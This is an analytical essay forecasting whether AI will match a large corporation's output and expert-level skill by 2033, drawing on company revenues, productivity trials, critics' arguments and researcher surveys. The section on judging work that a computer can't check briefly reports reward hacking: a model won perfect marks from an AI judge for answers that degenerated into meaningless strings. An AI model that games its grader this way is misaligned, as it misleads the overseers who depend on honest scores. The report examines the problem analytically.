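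OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its figures are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that an unnamed person told Bloomberg the company's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. But the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) says OpenAI told investors that month that the figure was about $50 billion. The sources may have used a different definition, but a 40% gap is a good reason to treat any single run rate with caution. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate then stayed at $50 billion for two months.

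| Company | Revenue | Period | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | $611 billion | Year to January 2023 | Audited |
| Amazon | $514 billion | 2022 | Audited |
| Anthropic | $4.59 billion | 2025 | Audited, as American rules require for annual accounts in a prospectus |
| Anthropic | About $35 billion | Year to September 2026 | Calculated from the filings; the rules allow unaudited figures for 2026 |
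| Anthropic | $81 billion | Run rate, 31 October 2026 | Company figure, not audited |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion | Run rate, end of November 2026 | Press report |

The two run rates add up to $131 billion, about a fifth of Walmart's revenue in 2023. But the claim says "one of" the largest corporations, so matching a smaller company might be enough. UnitedHealth, roughly the tenth largest at the time, took in $324 billion in 2022. The next table shows how fast the combined run rate would have to grow to reach each level by May 2033.

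| Level to reach | Revenue | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth, 2022 | $324 billion | 15% |
| Amazon, 2022 | $514 billion | 23% |
| Walmart, year to January 2023 | $611 billion | 27% |
| Walmart, if prices rise 2.5% a year for ten years | $780 billion | 32% |

These rates are far below recent growth. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and if both companies kept growing at that rate, they would pass Walmart's $611 billion in about a year. But growth is already slowing. Anthropic's revenue had grown 144% the quarter before, and OpenAI's latest results were nearly 20% below its projections. Even so, growth could slow a great deal more and still exceed 32% a year.

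The total of $131 billion is only a rough measure of the industry. It leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta and every Chinese developer. It also combines two accounting methods, since Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. And some of Anthropic's revenue hardly reflects productive work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI developers who used Claude's answers to train their own models.

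The bigger problem is that revenue measures the price of work, which may differ greatly from the amount of work done. If a company pays $2 for an AI translation that would have cost $60 from a translator, only the $2 counts as revenue. The price of a fixed level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, so AI could do five times as much work next year for the same revenue. Much of the work also earns nothing directly. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, only 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

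Revenue can also overstate how much useful work AI does, because most of Anthropic's customers pay for the computing they use whether or not the result is any good. Anthropic still earns money when an agent spends an hour trying to fix a program and breaks it.

### Value added

A retailer's revenue is a poor measure of its own work because most of the money goes to the companies that made the goods. Walmart paid $464 billion for the goods it sold in the year to January 2023, which left $148 billion of its revenue. That is still somewhat more than its value added, since Walmart also bought electricity, transport and advertising.

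Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. That leaves $7 billion, equivalent to $28 billion a year, or about a fifth of Walmart's figure. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it came from revaluing financial instruments as the company's own value rose, which has no bearing on how much Anthropic produced.

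OpenAI's value added was probably negative in the third quarter. Value added equals operating profit plus staff costs and depreciation (the wear on a company's own equipment). OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its staff costs and depreciation would have to exceed that amount for its value added to be positive.

OpenAI's loss is a poor measure of how much work its systems do, because much of it pays for training and research, which should produce revenue later. AI developers' spending on computing is also revenue for data-centre owners and chip makers. If running those computers counts as AI's productive activity, most of what OpenAI and Anthropic charge should count too, and the right figure is closer to $131 billion than to $28 billion.

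An AI company's value added also excludes gains that go to its customers. If an engineering firm uses Claude to finish a design in half the time and charges the same price, its profit rises, but Anthropic's accounts show only the fee the firm paid for Claude.

### Working hours

Comparing hours of work avoids the problem of prices. Walmart had about 2.1 million employees in 2023. A firm with two million employees would work 4 billion hours a year if each worked a full 2,000 hours. Many shop workers are part-time, and at an average of 1,500 hours the total would be 3 billion.

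A successful agent-hour here means work that would take a competent person an hour and that the user accepts. AI would have to complete 4 billion of these a year, or about 11 million a day. This measure treats an hour of stacking shelves as equal to an hour of legal drafting.

AI would have to attempt much more than that because many attempts fail. If it succeeds 46% of the time, as OpenAI's agents did on research tasks of two to four hours, it has to attempt 8.7 billion hours of work. If people also spend nine minutes checking each hour of attempted work, including the failures, each attempted hour saves 0.46 − 0.15 = 0.31 hours, and the work it has to attempt rises to 12.9 billion hours. At 28 minutes of checking per hour, the saving disappears, so no number of attempts would be enough.

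Nobody publishes the number of successful agent-hours, but revenue gives a rough idea of whether 4 billion is plausible. At a run rate of $131 billion, AI does that much work if customers pay an average of no more than $33 for each successful hour. Ord's estimates for agents at their cheapest ran from $0.40 to $40 an hour, and most of them are below that price. But some of the revenue comes from conversations that replace no work.

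Time savings are another way to estimate the total. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If it saved each of them four minutes of work a week, it would save about 4 billion hours a year. American workers surveyed in late 2024 reported savings equal to 1.4% of all working hours, according to *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's research project on AI use. Americans work roughly 280 billion hours a year, so 1.4% is about 3.9 billion hours, almost exactly the firm's total.

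By this measure, AI might have matched the working hours of one of the largest corporations within two years of the claim. But these are hours that people saved while using AI, whereas OpenAI's executives wrote that AI systems would "carry out" the activity. The total for work that AI does by itself is much smaller, and there is no good estimate of it. The survey also relies on people knowing how much time AI saves them, and a trial with programmers suggests that they may not.

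### Why faster work may not mean more output

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

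AI seems to have slowed these programmers down partly because they already knew the code very well, so it had little to add. They also spent time reading and correcting its suggestions, and rejected more than half of them. The result doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general, and the models tested were from early 2025. The more lasting finding is that skilled people were wrong even about whether AI sped up the work or slowed it down.

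METR began a follow-up with newer tools later in 2025 and published the first results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). These figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

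Later studies of code find larger effects. He and colleagues found in July 2026 that pull requests (proposed changes to a program) doubled at one firm. In September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang reported that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

A simple calculation shows how both of those numbers could be right. Suppose that a share p of the work behind each release is coding and that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%). If the rest of the work takes as long as before, releases rise by a factor of

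1 / (1 − p + p / 2.8)

which equals 1.3 when p is about 0.36. On these assumptions, coding is a little over a third of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade colleagues to accept it. The 180% is the top of a range, so the true share may be different.

Review can be the tightest of these limits. If an agent writes ten changes a day and the one engineer who understands the system can check only four, the other six wait. The engineer could check less carefully, but then mistakes would reach customers, and fixing them would take up some of the time AI saved.

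Demand can limit output even when more apps are released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found no matching increase in downloads. More apps don't give people more time to use them, so much of the extra software may replace other software or go unused.

Anthropic's own numbers follow the same pattern. By its count, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Revenue per employee rose a little under fivefold over the past year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, and much of that increase came from better models and new customers. The earlier eightfold figure for merged code uses a different baseline, but the gap between 8 and 45 also suggests that lines of code are an unreliable measure of work.

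These limits are strongest in the short run. By 2033, firms will have had years to reorganise around cheap code, and AI can take over some of the reviewing and testing. Lower prices can also create demand, for example from small shops that could never afford software of their own. So although a 30% rise in releases is a fair measure of the effect so far, it is a poor basis for predicting the effect in 2033.

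### Adoption, jobs and economic growth

Large companies have taken up AI quickly. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

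Those numbers measure how widely large firms use AI better than how deeply they use it. A Fortune 500 company that spends $100,000 is spending less than it pays one senior programmer. Only about 250 customers had brought Anthropic $10 million or more, and the five largest accounted for a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. About a tenth of all American businesses told the Census Bureau in September 2025 that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share has risen since, but most firms are small and many have little office work.

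AI's effects on employment have been hard to find outside a few groups. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. AI saved its users about 3% of their time, but the records showed no significant change in pay or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 2%.

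*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a clearer effect on young Americans. Payroll records up to mid-2025 showed that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The fall may partly reflect a wider slump in technology hiring, though it persisted when the researchers compared workers within the same firms.

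Neither study measures AI's output. A firm could use AI to do a lot of extra work without laying anyone off, or it could lay people off because it expects AI to do their work, then find that AI can't.

So far, AI has affected GDP mainly through spending on construction and equipment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers and software, about 4% of the American economy, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This spending builds the capacity to run AI, so it reflects how much investors expect AI to produce rather than how much it has produced. Some of the equipment was imported, and imports don't add to American GDP.

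The lack of a visible productivity boom isn't evidence against the output part of the forecast. World GDP was $118 trillion in 2025. Walmart had $148 billion left in 2023 after paying for its goods, which is 0.13% of that. AI could add the same amount over several years, and economists would have trouble distinguishing it from the ordinary errors and revisions in the statistics.

### How quickly AI can spread

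The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is slow because firms have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Laws and professional rules may have to change too.

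Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first, when they replaced the central steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else in place. Productivity rose only when they rebuilt factories around many small motors, some 40 years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly in work where errors are dangerous. They describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases once it was in use.

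Narayanan and Kapoor also question claims that people are adopting AI faster than earlier technologies. Most surveys count both a person who asks a chatbot one question a week and a programmer who runs agents all day as users. When they made this argument, surveys suggested that AI assisted with only a small percentage of American working hours.

The best reply is that AI companies' revenue has exceeded most forecasts. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. Businesses don't usually increase spending fivefold in five months on something they haven't learned to use. AI agents are also easier to adopt than electric motors were, because a firm that already works on computers can start without rebuilding anything.

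Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this revenue comes disproportionately from programming, where computers can test the work and mistakes are usually easy to undo. Rapid growth there doesn't show that hospitals, courts or building firms will follow. This is plausible, and it would explain why spending has grown so much faster than any effect on productivity or jobs.

AI could match a large corporation's output without transforming hospitals or courts. Even Walmart's full revenue in 2023 was only about 0.5% of today's world GDP, and AI could reach that by spreading deeply through software, customer service and a few other kinds of office work. AI could therefore do as much work as one large corporation by 2033 even if transforming the whole economy takes until 2060.

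Anthropic has bet that growth will continue by committing to about $900 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. About $452 billion of that is due by the end of 2030, which is over $100 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion at the third quarter's rate. If customers don't spend enough to cover these costs, Anthropic may have to renegotiate or raise more money, and the industry's revenue could stop growing before it reaches Walmart's.

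A price war could have the same result. If cheap models from many developers became good enough for most office work, AI revenue might level off at $200 billion while the amount of work AI did kept growing. AI would then do several times as many hours of work as one of 2023's largest corporations, but with lower sales.

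## Arguments that present methods lack something experts have

Some researchers think more computing power and spending will never turn today's systems into experts, because the systems lack an ability that professionals depend on. These researchers disagree about which ability.

These arguments could support the conclusion that present methods will not be enough, or the stronger conclusion that no method will be enough by May 2033. Only the stronger conclusion contradicts the 2023 claim, because OpenAI's executives didn't say how developers would build such systems. Suppose someone gives present methods a 25% chance of producing expert-level AI in time. If those methods fail, she thinks there is a 40% chance that researchers will find what is missing and put it to use before the deadline. Her overall estimate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 55%, so she doubts present methods but still thinks the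 skill part of the claim is more likely than not to come true.

### What 76% of surveyed researchers doubted

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025 as part of a report on 17 areas of AI research (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

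The question covered every current approach, not just language models, but it didn't cover whether or when new approaches would succeed. A researcher who expected a breakthrough in 2028 would have given the same answer as one who expected none this century. AGI may also require more than the skill part of the 2023 claim.

The meaning of "scaling up current approaches" has also become less clear. Reasoning models were six months old when the report came out, and developers have since changed how they train models and how models keep notes. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in academia and 19% in companies, according to a summary by Teun van der Weij. Academics seldom see unreleased models, which may make them too pessimistic, while company researchers have a stake in success. The survey is good evidence that many researchers expected to need new ideas, but very weak evidence about what AI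 will be able to do in 2033.

### Adapting to what is new

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, distinguishes skill from intelligence. According to The Decoder, he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building a road to somewhere new. Experts need both, since some of their cases aren't covered by any textbook. Chollet argued that language models do well on tasks that resemble their training data and badly on other tasks. If so, high scores on familiar tasks make AI look closer to matching experts than it is. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that training on ever more data had "plateaued on true generalization".

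His best evidence came in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzle worlds come without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

up to a maximum of 1. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore gets only 1%. This harsh formula doesn't explain the low scores, though. The ARC Prize Foundation planned to stop agents at five times the human count, so any level they completed would have earned at least 4%. An average below 1% means that the models failed to complete most levels. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar environment with a harness that people had built for it, and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

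Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. Within six months, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. With OpenAI's special harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, although the foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. By mid-November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97% in ARC Prize's *Results*. That list gives Astra's higher score, from the special harness, so the other scores may also come from special harnesses.

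These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't work out unfamiliar rules, at least in small puzzle worlds, but they don't show how far the ability extends. Chollet had predicted in February that the test would last about a year, and that scores would rise quickly if developers trained for it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 78.1% on the second but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so success at static puzzles doesn't guarantee success at interactive ones. The leading developers may therefore have trained their models on similar games, in which case the games Astra met were new but of a familiar kind.

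The foundation's analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, does not call the model AGI. In October, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted a harsher remark of his, that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. He said that in 2024, long before these results.

The remaining part of the argument concerns open-ended settings. It would be much weaker if an agent could join an unfamiliar organisation and learn its unwritten rules as quickly as a new employee, but no published trial has shown this yet.

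### Learning on the job

People spent an average of about ten minutes on each ARC-AGI-3 game in a 90-minute session, whereas professionals keep learning for years. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, considers models' inability to learn this way the main obstacle to AGI. His *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) argues that employees are valuable largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it begins each session with the same abilities. An employee who starts out worse than the model may therefore overtake it within months.

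Patel spent about a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast. He could correct a model's work, but the model didn't retain the correction in the next session unless he put it in the instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next beginner written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play well that way, because much of the skill can't be put into words.

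Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the same complaint in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He also explained why developers can't simply train a model on its own reflections after each day's work. The reflections are too similar, as when a chatbot asked for jokes keeps telling the same few. Training on them narrows what the model can produce and eventually ruins the model. New training can also overwrite old abilities.

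One reply is that a model can keep its experience in its context, the text it can read while it works. A person who reads and writes 10,000 tokens an hour gets through about 20 million in a 2,000-hour work-year, ten times as many as a 2-million-token context can hold. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every other, so a context ten times as long requires 100 times as many comparisons. Patel made a similar point about going from 2 million tokens to a billion, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). That increase would require 250,000 times as many comparisons, so longer contexts alone are unlikely to be enough.

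Models don't have to retain every word, however. Latent Space reports that Astra has an experimental feature for keeping notes and searching earlier contexts during long tasks. Memory can make a large difference, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. The standard harness removes the model's reasoning after each move and keeps only its notes, while OpenAI's harness keeps the reasoning too, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, without any change to its parameters. A model can therefore learn the rules of a ten-minute game from its context, though this doesn't show that it can learn a profession that way.

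Developers can also retrain models on data from their use. In 2025 the makers of the code editor Cursor did this several times a day with their autocomplete model, using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. This improved the model for everyone, but the method works best with millions of quick judgments from users, which a lawyer with one difficult client can't supply.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that if models could soon learn on the job, this training would be pointless, and if they couldn't, AGI was not close. But training models in particular skills might be enough for the 2023 claim to come true. Developers have to train a model in accounting only once, and every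 copy then has the skill, whereas each human accountant has to study for years. This approach should work best where the job is much the same at every firm, and less well where the work depends on knowing particular people and a project's history.

An agent that kept getting better at one job for several months, as a new employee does, would be strong evidence against Patel's argument. Nobody has published such a result. Patel predicted that in 2026 developers would release something they called continual learning, but that matching people at it might take another five to ten years. Astra's notes are a small step towards continual learning.

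### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models lack a "world model", an internal model that predicts the results of an action. Experts need such predictions to plan. Text leaves out much of what people learn by seeing and touching things, so he concludes that a system trained mainly on text will never plan as well as a person.

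To support this, he calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes, at roughly 2 megabytes a second. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of data as text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison shows how much children learn without reading, but bytes are a poor measure of information because most moments of a child's day look almost the same as the moment before.

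LeCun has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong. If each token has a chance e of leading to an error from which the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

The argument that accumulating errors make a model's long answers unreliable has failed. It assumes that any error ruins the answer, so at an average of one error per 10,000 tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens almost never. But reasoning models can often notice a mistake and go back, so most errors aren't fatal. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem and produced a proof that passed a computer check.

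Astra's work on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the broader argument too. Its notes on each puzzle world used a compact shorthand to describe the positions of objects, the rules governing them and its planned moves. When testers let it write programs, it simulated one maze's moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened. Marcus (2026), who has argued for almost a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, was pleased by this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but added that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

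LeCun could fairly answer that a maze is much simpler than a kitchen. In the freelance trials, AI drew houses whose windows changed position between pictures, a mistake that an architect with a mental model of the building would not make. The best evidence against him would be a model trained mainly on text that predicted physical events as well as an engineer does, or a robot that used such a model to do a skilled manual job. So far, robots whose control systems were developed from language models provide only partial evidence.

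Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match one-year-olds at perception and movement, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect movement but very little time to perfect abstract reasoning. People therefore find walking easy and algebra hard, even though walking may need far more computation. Robots also have no supply of training data comparable to the text on the internet.

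By the start of 2026, robots were working outside laboratories, mostly in narrow jobs:

- **Driving:** Waymo's cars made more than 14 million trips in 2025 with nobody at the wheel, in a few cities. The project began in 2009.
- **Factory work:** Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant, repeating the same task.
- **Housework:** 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, but planned to have a person control it remotely for chores it had not learned.
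- **Learning new tasks:** Physical Intelligence showed a robot arm making espresso for most of a day after practising with reinforcement learning.

None of these robots was close to matching an electrician, who has to find a fault behind an unfamiliar wall and repair it without causing another. But the shortage of training data is easing. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

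The history of self-driving cars is still a reason to expect slow progress in robotics. Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on them for five years, says each extra nine of reliability takes about as much work as the last. Going from 90% to 99% is therefore only one of several steps, and a robot that works nearly every time in a demonstration may be years from working unsupervised. This makes physical skill the ability in which AI is most likely to remain below expert level in 2033. That would matter to the 2023 claim only if its "domains" include manual work.

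### Judging work that a computer can't check

Robots at least show quickly whether they have dropped something. A program can mark a mathematical answer even faster, and much of AI's recent progress has depended on such marks. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem many times, and a program gives each attempt a mark, r, of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training method then makes the tokens in each attempt more or less likely, in proportion to

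r − r̄

where r̄ is the average mark. If four attempts out of 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a push of +0.75 and each failure a push of −0.25. If all 16 fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing.

Karpathy calls reinforcement learning terrible, though he thinks earlier methods were much worse. It applies a single score, given at the end of an attempt, to every step, so it reinforces a pointless detour as strongly as the idea that solved the problem. It can distinguish the two only over a great many attempts, which requires reliable scores that take little effort to produce.

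Tasks that depend on judgement don't provide quick, reliable feedback. The professionals who judged office work for GDPval took over an hour per comparison and often disagreed. At an hour each, marking a million attempts would take 500 people a year. A lawyer might wait 18 months for a verdict to show whether a litigation strategy worked. If reinforcement learning is the main source of progress, AI should therefore improve quickly at checkable tasks and much more slowly at the rest of an expert's work. Marcus expects Astra to follow this pattern.

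Developers are using rubrics to try to make more work checkable. An expert lists what a good answer must contain and weights each item, and an AI grader decides which items an answer includes. If a legal memo can earn 5 points for the filing deadline, 3 for the leading precedent and 2 for clear advice, a memo missing only the precedent gets 7 out of 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) found that training a model this way raised its score on medical questions by up to about 30%, compared with training on an AI judge's overall rating.

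But the model may learn to get high scores from the grader without doing good work. Karpathy describes a model that received perfect marks from an AI judge for answers that began sensibly and then turned into meaningless strings of letters. The AI judge of freelance projects was also too lenient, passing almost three times as many as people did. Even an accurate grader can reward only what the expert thought to write down, and much of professional judgement is noticing things nobody listed.

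Another reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. On GDPval, where people judge the work, the best score rose from 47.6% to 74% in about five months. METR's ratings of AI-designed tests also improved within a year. These gains could come from carry-over, but developers may also have trained models on similar office tasks graded with rubrics.

Astra's own results are mixed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra improved on its predecessor by about 80 Elo points on long knowledge-work assignments, which under the Elo formula means winning 61% of direct comparisons. Its score fell by about as much on a test that weights tasks by their economic value. If skill at checkable tasks carried over reliably, we would expect both scores to rise.

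Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2023 claim, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He has compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably have a worse career than a more talented student who practised for 100 hours.

Recent successes don't settle whether present methods lack something experts have. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, but mathematics is where answers are easiest to check. The same month, a history professor reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had identified the creator of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes and found a new archival source, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Choosing where to search takes judgement, but a historian can check a proposed name against the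 records.

Refuting the argument would require a model to improve at work that only experts can judge about as fast as it improves at mathematics, without special training in that work. GDPval and METR's ratings show improvement, but outsiders can't rule out special training, because companies don't publish what they train on.

### How long a missing method might take

None of these critics has shown that the problems will outlast the decade. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), Karpathy called them "tractable" and "surmountable" but difficult, and said that on average it "just feels like a decade". A decade from that interview is October 2035, more than two years after the 2023 claim's deadline, but he was describing an intuition. In the video version of *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel forecast that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as people do. Sutskever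 estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away, or 2030 to 2045.

In late 2026, about six and a half years remained before the deadline, and new methods have sometimes spread within that time. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than six years later. Reasoning models went from their first release to almost perfect scores on the hardest FrontierMath problems in two years. However, these are examples of ideas that worked, and researchers also spend years on ideas that don't.

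The number of missing pieces matters as much as the speed of progress. Some sceptics list six unsolved problems, adding planning at several levels of detail, learning from video and greater reliability to those above. If each problem independently had an 80% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all six would be only 26%. But the problems overlap, since a system that learned efficiently from video might also plan better and make fewer mistakes. If three discoveries would solve all six, and each had the same independent 80% chance, the overall chance would be 51%. AI could also exceed experts in most office work even if some of the problems remained unsolved.

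## What researchers, forecasters and company leaders predict

Karpathy, Patel and Sutskever each gave a personal estimate. Surveys collect hundreds or thousands of estimates, and several are directly relevant to 2033. The answers range from 0% to more than 50%. Part of that range reflects real disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from how researchers worded the questions and combined the replies.

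### AI Impacts' four surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Some forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others forecast the full automation of labour, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues report the forecast dates from the first three surveys, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports those from the fourth.

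| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Over eight years, researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2023 AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues instead of two, but authors from the new venues had similar opinions, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

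Forecasts for particular tasks hardly changed over the same period. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a song that could pass for a hit artist's. The expected date came forward by one year on average, though it moved later for 11 of the tasks. The HLMI date came forward by 13 years, which would be hard to explain if researchers had based it on their views on individual tasks. It probably reflects a general impression of how fast the field is moving.

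The task forecasts may be a better guide to the 2023 claim, because it covers "most domains", not all. In 2023, researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded labs could build a system for the task in under a year if it chose to. But many of the tasks were video games and other tests that hardly resemble an expert's work.

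For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The low response rate is a weakness because people who expect a lot from AI may have been more willing to reply. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but that check can't show whether people who replied held different opinions from those who didn't, because nobody had recorded the opinions of the second group.

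The other weakness is that the answers are old. The respondents gave them in December 2024, though the results came out only in September 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. They answered two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR gave a time horizon of one hour. Their forecast of 2042 is the newest in the series, but it is a poor guide to what they would say after seeing the models of 2026.

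### Every task and every job

In all four surveys, respondents predicted that full automation of labour would come more than half a century after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the two groups presumably had similar beliefs about AI, and most of the gap must have come from the questions themselves.

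The group forecasting full automation may have given later dates partly because its members first had to think about particular jobs and name one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about midwives or judges may well give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task".

In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and projected that rate of progress forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, or about 2042. This is closer to the HLMI date than to the date for full automation, but it describes the typical area of AI research, and HLMI would require even the slowest area to reach human level.

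Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that a single estimate makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument. Of seven academic works he found that quoted a date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date. Pooling is a sensible protection against selective quotation, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. If one question misled people, the pooled date still contains part of that error.

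### What the 2023 survey implies for 2033

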